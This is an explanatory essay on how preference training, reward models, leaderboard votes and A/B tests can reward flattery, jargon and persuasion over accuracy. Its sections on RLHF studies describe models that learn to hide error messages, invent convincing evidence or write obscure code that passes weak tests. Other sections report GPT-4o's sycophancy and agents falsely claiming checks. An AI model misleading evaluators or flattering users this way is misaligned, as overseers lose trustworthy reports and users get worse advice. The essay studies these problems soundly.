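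Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) had four chat models answer social surveys in the role of people from particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two real respondents. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real responses, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate of agreement on every survey. A small number of examples could move a model further from the human rate. The fourth model started close to it, but early fine-tuning pushed the model to about 2.2 times that rate before it recovered.

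In a second experiment, the same four models wrote computer programs. Two produced more varied programs than human programmers did and two produced less varied ones, and fine-tuning on human programs moved all four toward the human level. This happened because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its examples, so with enough data the model approaches that level whether it started above or below it. Preference training has a narrower target, and Skobelev and colleagues note that more preference data doesn't remove this kind of narrowing. A developer who wants a model to give the percentile answer could therefore fine-tune it on plenty of examples by inventory planners, but somebody would first have to recognize those examples as good.

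### What reward models add

A reward model can also favor features that its raters do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to contain more of it, changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with each reward model's choice.

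Across all features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority about 40% of the time. The rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to prefer it (+0.36). Lists were the exception. The reward models chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much.

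The training data partly explains this. All four reward models learned from the same preference data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may not reflect a liking for jargon, since experts who use technical terms may also give better answers. A reward model can't easily separate these two causes. When the researchers varied only the jargon, people no longer preferred it, but the reward models still scored answers with jargon higher.

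Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer was padded with one of the features. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, because the extra training overcorrected. Average disagreement across the five features fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

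These biases don't all favor the familiar. A reward model that favors vague answers would undervalue the percentile answer because it states a specific rule, while one that favors jargon might overvalue it for containing the word "percentile". The study also doesn't measure how much training on these models' scores would change a chatbot.

### Raters who see only part of the evidence

Even a careful rater with no preference for jargon or lists can be wrong about things they can't see. An AI assistant may search the web or run dozens of commands before it reports back, and the user may see only the report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this situation mathematically. In the model, the AI sees everything, while the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges on that basis. RLHF then trains the AI to maximize how good its behavior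 looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error. Overestimation error is the average amount by which behavior looks better than it is, counting the cases where it looks worse as zero. Underestimation error is the average amount by which it looks worse than it is, with the other cases counting as zero. It follows that

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

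If neither the behavior that is truly best nor the behavior that looks best is best on both counts, moving from the first to the second raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The left side of the equation grows, so the right side must grow too, which means that overestimation increases, underestimation decreases, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both to Daniel Filan with the example of a child whose parents tell him to clean the house. If the child sweeps the dirt under the furniture, that is deceptive inflation. If he keeps carrying his broom through the living room to show his parents that he is working, that is overjustification, because it slows down the cleaning and interrupts their television. An AI can learn "deceptive"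 behavior by trial and error, without intending to deceive, if the misleading behavior earns better ratings.

The paper's two examples involve installing software. In the first, the AI can hide error messages, and the rater sees only a log. If the rater is too quick to assume that no error message means no error, the AI learns to hide the messages. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message in the log, so a suspicious rater may assume that the AI skipped the installation. The AI then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

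The theorem also applies to the bakery, where the owner reads the answer but can't see the future profits. Suppose again that the percentile answer deserves a 2 but gets a 0, while the plain answer deserves a 1 and gets a 1. The percentile answer is best, but its underestimation error is 2. RLHF moves the model to the plain answer, which lowers the underestimation error from 2 to 0 and the true value from 2 to 1. This meets the formal definition of overjustification, even though the model hasn't justified anything and has only stopped giving an answer that people underrate.

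The theorem establishes the direction of the error but not its size. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues also asked whether a developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct the error. In four small simulations based on the software examples, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behavior. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account learned it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

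The correction can fail because some outcomes look identical to the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so nobody can learn from ratings, however many, how much the rater would mind the difference. The correction can also fail because, in practice, nobody knows raters' beliefs exactly.

### Do models learn to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with real people that looked for deceptive inflation. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

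The researchers trained small models with rewards meant to imitate fallible human judgment. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Arena's leaderboard. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the answers produced after RLHF, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The table shows how often people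 accepted wrong answers.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from leaderboard votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increase reflects changes in the models' answers, not carelessness among the people checking them. After training, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students thought of. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often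 when it was wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the models trained to answer questions about passages had little chance of answering correctly. During training, the software cut each passage down to its first few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that about 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. When a model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the model could improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

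Chandna and colleagues fixed the training for the version that used leaderboard votes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and improved the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose above 70% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

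The critics next left passages missing or shortened again but kept their other changes. Accuracy again stayed near 50%, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original training. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, while the new model or the new instructions prevented the decline.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article. They said shortening texts is common in popular training software, and companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do it. They also pointed out that they had never instructed a model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention these restrictions. They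 add that judges in the earlier research it drew on had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

The critics have the stronger argument about the reading task. A reward model that isn't given the passage reasonably imitates a rater who doesn't look anything up, but most developers would try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade when it can't learn to be correct, but not that RLHF would replace correct answers with persuasive ones in a model that can give both. The repaired version of the experiment suggests that it wouldn't.

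The programming result is harder to dismiss. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the two easiest tests are a plausible stand-in for a hurried human check. Chandna and colleagues expect these flaws to explain some of the effect but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or show people their repaired reading model's answers.

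## What votes on public leaderboards reward

One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment was trained on votes from Arena's leaderboard. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. In October, investors put another $200 million into the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

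### What a gap in scores means

Arena stretches the Bradley–Terry scale, as chess ratings do, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If model A leads model B by D points, the probability that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 30 points gives about 54%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

The top models have similar scores even when their ranks are far apart. In the text ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, which IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501. Voters would prefer the first to the tenth about 54% of the time. A week later, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 30th, 45 points behind the leader, so it would win about 44% of votes against the leader. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon had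 only 4,262 votes and a margin of error of 10 points, which is more than its lead over second place.

A small gap between two models can mean that they are about equally good or that voters can't see the difference. The gaps are wider in Arena's ranking for building web pages, where the top ten spanned 81 points in the same November week, enough for the first to beat the tenth 61% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 led that ranking and the one for agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, but it came seventh in the text ranking, level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Voters can see whether a web page works, so their votes may separate good models from mediocre ones more clearly there. But the models may also differ more at building web pages than at conversation.

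A single score also averages over every kind of question. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models on two tasks. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The questions came mostly from the first task at the start, then shifted toward the second. When the researchers retired one model halfway through, the final ranking changed because that model's old results no longer reflected the current mix of questions. The mix on the real leaderboard changes too. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half in January 2025.

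Visitors also choose their own topics. Singh and colleagues mention a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that refer to Chaucer. A model that is brilliant on Chaucer neither gains nor loses votes for it there, so the votes give a developer no reason to remove that ability or to protect it from damage by other changes.

### Subtracting style

A long, neatly formatted answer may win votes for its appearance. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the leaderboard at the time, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

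log-odds that A wins = (sA − sB) + c × (style difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the coefficient c measures how much the style feature sways voters. Fitting the formula to the votes gives c and the models' scores together. LMSYS began with separate coefficients for four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

The correction works because a model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often with its long answers than with its short ones, the regression attributes the extra wins to length and removes them from the model's score.

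In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted coefficients of this kind to votes on AI models that search the web. The coefficient for length, c, was 0.334. If that is on the usual log-odds scale, an answer one unit longer on the study's normalized measure would beat an equally good rival 58% of the time. A model would need a 58-point lead to win that often on merit, which is more than the gap between first and thirtieth place in the text ranking.

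Style control can only correct for features that somebody has measured. Headers are easy to count, but assertiveness is harder to measure. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, and any votes a model wins this way stay in its score. Style control doesn't correct for the familiarity of ideas either. If voters reject the percentile answer because they have never heard of the rule, a correction for lists and headers won't restore those votes. A leaderboard could use a base model to measure familiarity, as Zhang and colleagues did, and correct for it too, but familiarity isn't among the four features LMSYS controls for.

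The correction can also subtract too much. A longer answer may be padded or may contain something the visitor needed, and a regression on length removes the reward for both. The right correction also depends on the question. When people only wanted to look up a fact, Miroyan and colleagues' coefficient for length was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Arena says there is nothing wrong with rewarding style, because good formatting and prose help people understand an answer, but it worries more that a stylish answer will hide mistakes.

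### Citations and false claims

Citations can make an answer look more reliable than it is. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on 13 models that search the web, from a pool of 11,650 users in 136 countries. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). The researchers then had a language model compare claims with the pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (0.273) as citations that supported the claim (0.285).

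So voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones. This fits the experiment with physicians, who accepted wrong advice far more often when it came with a citation. But this is only a correlation, and a model that cites many pages may also have done more research and written a better answer. The language model that labeled the citations may also have made mistakes.

Votes also depended on more than the number of citations. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than comparable models and still took the top three places. Voters tended to prefer answers that cited forums and social media over answers that cited Wikipedia. They may have had good reason. When the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

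Citations may have determined much of the early ranking. When Arena analyzed about 7,000 of the first votes and controlled for the number of citations, the models' ranks converged, and several models tied.

An audit that Arena published in July 2026 provides the most direct comparison of votes with accuracy. Arena extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from answers in about 170,000 battles, and AI agents searched the web to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true and an answer contained five claims on average, or about two false claims for every three answers. Arena then scored the models on factual accuracy alone, and these scores had a positive but weak correlation with the models' scores from votes.

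Part of the reason is how Arena measured accuracy. An answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one false one, although most people would prefer the second. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims. Voters who mark down refusals aren't misjudging them, so even a perfect judge of usefulness wouldn't cast votes that correlate perfectly with this measure.

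The trend over time is more worrying, because scores from votes have risen for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models in the audit were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series. Companies can evidently get better at winning votes without making their models more accurate. The audit doesn't show that pursuing votes made any model less accurate.

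Claude Opus 4.8 is a suggestive case. It was the most accurate Opus model in July, ahead of 4.5, but in the November rankings it was about 20 points behind the older, less accurate Opus 4.6. At that gap, voters would choose 4.6 over 4.8 about 53% of the time. The preference is slight, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### Harder questions

If voters can't tell good models apart on easy questions, harder questions might help them do so. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, from December 2025, compares 139 models' scores on all prompts with their scores on Arena Expert, a subset containing only the hardest prompts from expert users. With style controlled for, the median reasoning model scored 15 points higher on Arena Expert than on all prompts, and the median model without reasoning scored 9 points lower.

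That shift is modest, since a 24-point advantage wins about 53% of the votes. Individual models moved much further. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is practically a tie. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 was 105 points ahead, enough to win 65% of the time. Opus 4.5 gained more than any other model (85 points, in the version without reasoning), so this pair is an extreme example of how much general votes can hide. Several versions of GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI had withdrawn for sycophancy, lost 18 to 39 points.

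Votes on all questions combined can hide a large difference between models, even when every voter is competent. Suppose that 1 question in 10 is hard, that model A wins 65% of the votes against model B on hard questions, and that the two models tie on the rest. A then wins 51.5% of all votes and leads by about 10 Elo points. With about 4,000 votes, this lead is no larger than the margin of error.

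LMArena suggests that the models separate because experts have higher standards. That may be true, but the comparison changes both the questions and the voters. A hard prompt can separate two models because one of them obviously fails at it. The person judging the answers may not be an expert either, since people often ask hard questions because they don't know the answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to experts and to ordinary visitors. If only the experts could see the difference, the general ranking would be missing something that ordinary voters can't recognize. If both groups could see it, the general ranking would only need more hard questions.

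### Choosing among 27 versions

Singh and colleagues say that a company typically ends a model's development with several candidates that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. A clear lead on Arena can decide which one the company releases, and any ability that only the others had then never reaches the public.

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million Arena battles and 243 models. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Arena published scores only for released models, so a company could test many versions and show the best result.

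The Llama 4 release had already caused a dispute. Meta had entered a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the leaderboard, and this wasn't the version people could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies.

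In this episode, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for votes but released a different one. The leaderboard ranking therefore misled readers about the model they could download. This suggests that leaderboard votes don't always determine which models people get to use.

The best of many versions gets a high score for two reasons. Voters really do like it more, and it has probably had more good luck than the others, since every score contains some random error. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the total gain at about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend entirely on how widely the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It calculates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this bonus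 disappears as new votes come in.

Cohere's own trials on Arena leave the size of the effect uncertain. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error overlap within each pair.

LMArena is probably right about luck, but it also argues that any sizable gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping companies find their best model is good. Both arguments assume that the version voters like best is the best version. Suppose the 27 versions really differ in popularity, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most popular will be about 40 points above the average, and new votes will confirm its lead without showing whether it is more useful or only more charming.

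Still, choosing by a poor measure of quality can be better than choosing at random. If popularity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.2 among the 27 versions, the most popular version would be about 0.4 standard deviations more accurate than average, while the most accurate would be about 2 standard deviations above average. The company would lose most of the accuracy it could have gained, but it would do worse than random only if voters tended to prefer less accurate versions. Arena's audit found a weak positive correlation across different models, but the correlation might differ among versions of one model.

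In its reply to the paper, LMArena planned to state explicitly that any company may test several versions before release, and to mark which models it had retired. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score would stay "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't reveal how the rejected versions scored, which Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to disclose. Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first response for the same reason. He thought that letting companies hide low scores encourages them to game the ranking and lets them withhold useful information about how well they are doing.

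### Training for votes

Companies can also use Arena's data to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the platform, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. To test how much this data helps, they fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that examples from Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

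| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the exam score hardly changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, in which the model gets better at Arena's kind of question but not in general. The exam scores are also some evidence against the worry that training for approval destroys abilities. If the training had damaged the model's general knowledge, the copy with the most Arena data should have done worst on the exam, but it did better than the copy with 30%. A multiple-choice exam would miss subtler losses, such as a model no longer mentioning the percentile rule unless asked.

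LMArena points out that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, so training examples that resembled GPT-4o's answers could have raised the win rate even if they didn't make the model's answers better. Practice with similar questions could also explain some of the gain, and there is nothing wrong with a model getting better at the questions people ask.

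In October 2026 Arena trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million votes from real voters, along with scores for meeting explicit criteria. The model rose to second place on the live ranking of image generators. So training on votes, at least combined with other rewards, can produce a model that voters like much more. Arena's summary doesn't report whether the model became worse at anything.

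### What votes get right

The main argument for votes is that fixed tests are also flawed. A company can train on a test's questions or similar ones, and IT之家's report on Arena's funding says AI developers found this year that models could get high scores by exploiting a test's rules without having the ability it was meant to measure. Arena's visitors keep asking new questions, although Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

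The voter also knows what the question was for. Someone who asks for a birthday poem for a difficult uncle can judge the result better than a stranger with a scoring sheet. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of their conversations, and the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time when neither called a tie. Under the formula used earlier, two independent judges would agree that often if each picked the better answer 80% of the time. Users may also have had good private reasons for some of the votes that the experts disagreed with.

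In another experiment, Miroyan and colleagues put a model that couldn't search the web into the arena for models that could. Voters, who didn't know which model was which, liked its answers less. When the researchers put a searching model into the general arena, it did about as well as an ordinary model overall and better on questions of fact. So voters do respond to substance, at least when an answer lacks information they were looking for.

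Whether votes agree with objective tests is less clear. ArenaHard's ranking of models correlates 98.6% with Arena's, but an AI judge does the scoring, so this mainly shows that the judge can predict what voters like. The factual audit is a more independent check, and it found weak agreement. The French government's leaderboard had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard's ranking as reflecting what users prefer rather than how well models perform particular tasks.

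Arena has also started to measure things that its voters can't easily see. Visitors can switch to a ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%, though the default ranking still uses only votes. In October 2026 Arena published an "Alignment Index" based on 90,000 sessions in which agents did real work. It tracks whether agents do things nobody asked for, such as deleting files without permission, or claim to have made checks they never made. A visitor who reads only an agent's final report would have little reason to vote against the agent for such a false claim. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's preliminary ranking, but none were in the top ten of the November text ranking.

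## What A/B tests and user feedback measure

Arena's voters compare two answers and pick one, but a company running an A/B test has to infer from users' behavior which version of its chatbot is better. It randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version and keeps a similar group on the old one, so a holiday or a rival's launch affects both groups alike. After a few weeks or months, the company compares the groups and decides whether to give everyone the new version.

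Companies rely on A/B tests because their employees are bad at predicting what will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

The smaller the difference between two versions, the more users a test needs. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

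n = 16 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference the company wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation among users. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% of users return on a given day, σ² is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and detecting a rise of half a percentage point takes about 154,000 users in each group.

An ability that few people need hardly affects these averages. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 asks something like the bakery question, and the percentile answer makes those users 10 percentage points more likely to return. The overall return rate then rises by 0.01 points, and the company would need 384 million users in each group to detect it. If it compared only users who had asked such a question, 384 in each group would be enough, but somebody would first have to suspect that those questions were worth looking at.

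### When worse results raise the numbers

A test with many users can still mislead a company that measures the wrong thing. In one experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave people very poor results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more ads because the ads were now relatively more relevant. The bug looked like a success by the measures Bing's executives used to judge long-term progress, which were the company's share of all searches and its revenue.

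To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The company sets the number of users when it designs the test, and a rise in queries per session may mean that people are struggling, so neither number is a good measure of satisfaction. Sessions per user is a better measure because it should rise when people are satisfied and come back, but it is noisy, and running a test for longer hardly reduces the margin of error.

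A chatbot company that counts messages has the same problem. The bakery owner might send three more messages because the percentile answer is interesting or because it makes no sense. Return visits are a better sign of satisfaction, but an owner who is satisfied with the plain answer will also return.

### Changes that take time to judge

Users may also react differently to a change in the first week than they do later. In a test on its msn.com page, Microsoft replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it by 27%, but the increase for the Mail button shrank quickly each day. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, think that people kept clicking the Mail button because they expected it to open their usual mailbox, then tried the neighboring button to see whether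 it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying people.

The msn.com result is an example of a novelty effect, in which a change attracts use that soon fades. In a primacy effect, experienced users do worse with a new design until they learn it, so a short test unfairly favors the old one.

Primacy effects could lead a company to reject an unfamiliar improvement. Imagine a chatbot whose new style of answer lowers a satisfaction score by 5 points at first but raises it by 3 points once people have learned to use it. If half of the remaining disadvantage disappears every 30 days, the effect on day t is

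3 − 8 × 2^(−t/30)

The new version overtakes the old one after 42 days. A two-week test would show an average loss of 3.8 points, and a longer test would still show an average loss until about day 105. A half-life of 30 days is plausible. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practitioners, gives a similar figure for how long changes in social media ranking take to reach half their eventual effect on daily use.

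But Kohavi and colleagues found that such reversals almost never happen. They couldn't find a Microsoft experiment in which a statistically significant loss became a significant gain as users learned. Many apparent trends are noise. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. Kohavi and colleagues therefore advise companies to abandon an idea that is clearly losing after a couple of weeks.

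This is good evidence that short tests seldom reject improvements to web pages. It is weaker evidence about changes that take users months to learn, because a short test would end before users had learned them.

Longer tests have found that early results can reverse. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes Facebook's data scientists on an experiment in which some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. These users visited Facebook less at first, but after a year they were using it more than people who got the usual number. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that in longer studies at Google, people became less willing to click on ads after seeing bad ones. Short tests might miss this and suggest that more ads bring in more money. After the longer studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages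 by about half over two years, and the business benefited.

Hohnhold and colleagues separate what users have learned from the immediate effect of a change by giving both groups the same version after the test. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned during the test. They also track learning as it happens by comparing long-term users of the new version with people who get it for only one day.

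Companies can also withhold new features from some users, called a holdout group, for a long time. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook uses such a group to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. An AI company could do the same by keeping some customers on an old model, though it would have to keep running that model and deny those customers any real improvements.

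Chatbots may change too quickly for long tests of a single version. Google's long-term studies usually lasted about three months, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A new update would often have replaced the one being tested before a three-month study ended.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a company trusting users' approval over its experts' doubts. OpenAI normally tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one model. The changes in this update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and better use of memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

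A small shift in the weight of one reward can have a large effect. Say that a flattering answer scores 2 points higher than a frank one on the thumbs reward but 1 point lower on the main reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 30% and the main reward 70%, the flattering answer is 0.1 points behind overall. At 40% and 60%, it is 0.2 points ahead. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, training would produce the flattering answer 27% of the time in the first case and 88% of the time in the second. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

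Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to favor flattery. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens when users rate their own chats. A paid rater has no reason to enjoy praise for somebody else's business plan.

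None of OpenAI's standard checks before launch measured sycophancy. The expert testers, whose conversations with new models OpenAI calls "vibe checks", had mostly worried about a change in tone and style. Their impressions were the only evidence OpenAI had against launching, and the model had done well on the other tests and in the A/B test, so OpenAI launched it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model.

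The episode shows that users' approval can outweigh expert judgment in a decision to release a model, but not that the model lost an ability. OpenAI says it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. If the change worked, the model could still give franker answers when told to, so it had become less frank by default without losing the ability. OpenAI hasn't published measurements of how well the change worked.

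Users also helped to expose the problem within days. The test group may have had too few conversations in which flattery did obvious harm, and OpenAI admits that it hadn't paid much attention to people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Lambert suggests that the new model may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the test users may have judged their own conversations correctly.

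After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These rules give expert testers more influence, but experts can be wrong. OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem without identifying it as sycophancy, and two thirds of the ideas Microsoft's teams believed in failed to improve what they were meant to.

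Lambert thinks the release was an honest mistake. He writes that the people training model behavior at the leading companies weren't thinking about user retention at all. That may have been true of the researchers in May 2025, but by October OpenAI's product head was asking for 5% more daily users.

### Why people reward agreement

Users outside OpenAI's test like agreement too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

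The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given frank advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

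The imagined disputes are the better evidence that people misjudge quality, because the forum's users had clearly decided who was wrong. The real conflicts were ambiguous, and the chatbot had only the participant's account, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval. A reply that raised the other person's point of view without condemning the participant might have been just as popular as an approving one.

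In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot's quality rating was about half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 7. That difference is small for any one person, but an A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect it. Adding more users would only make the company more confident in the sycophantic version.

A longer test might not help either. Participants rated their likelihood of returning to the sycophantic chatbot for similar questions 13% higher, and users in OpenAI's test of the April update did return more often. A user who never apologizes may also lose a friend without connecting the loss to the chatbot.

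### Models that learn whom to flatter

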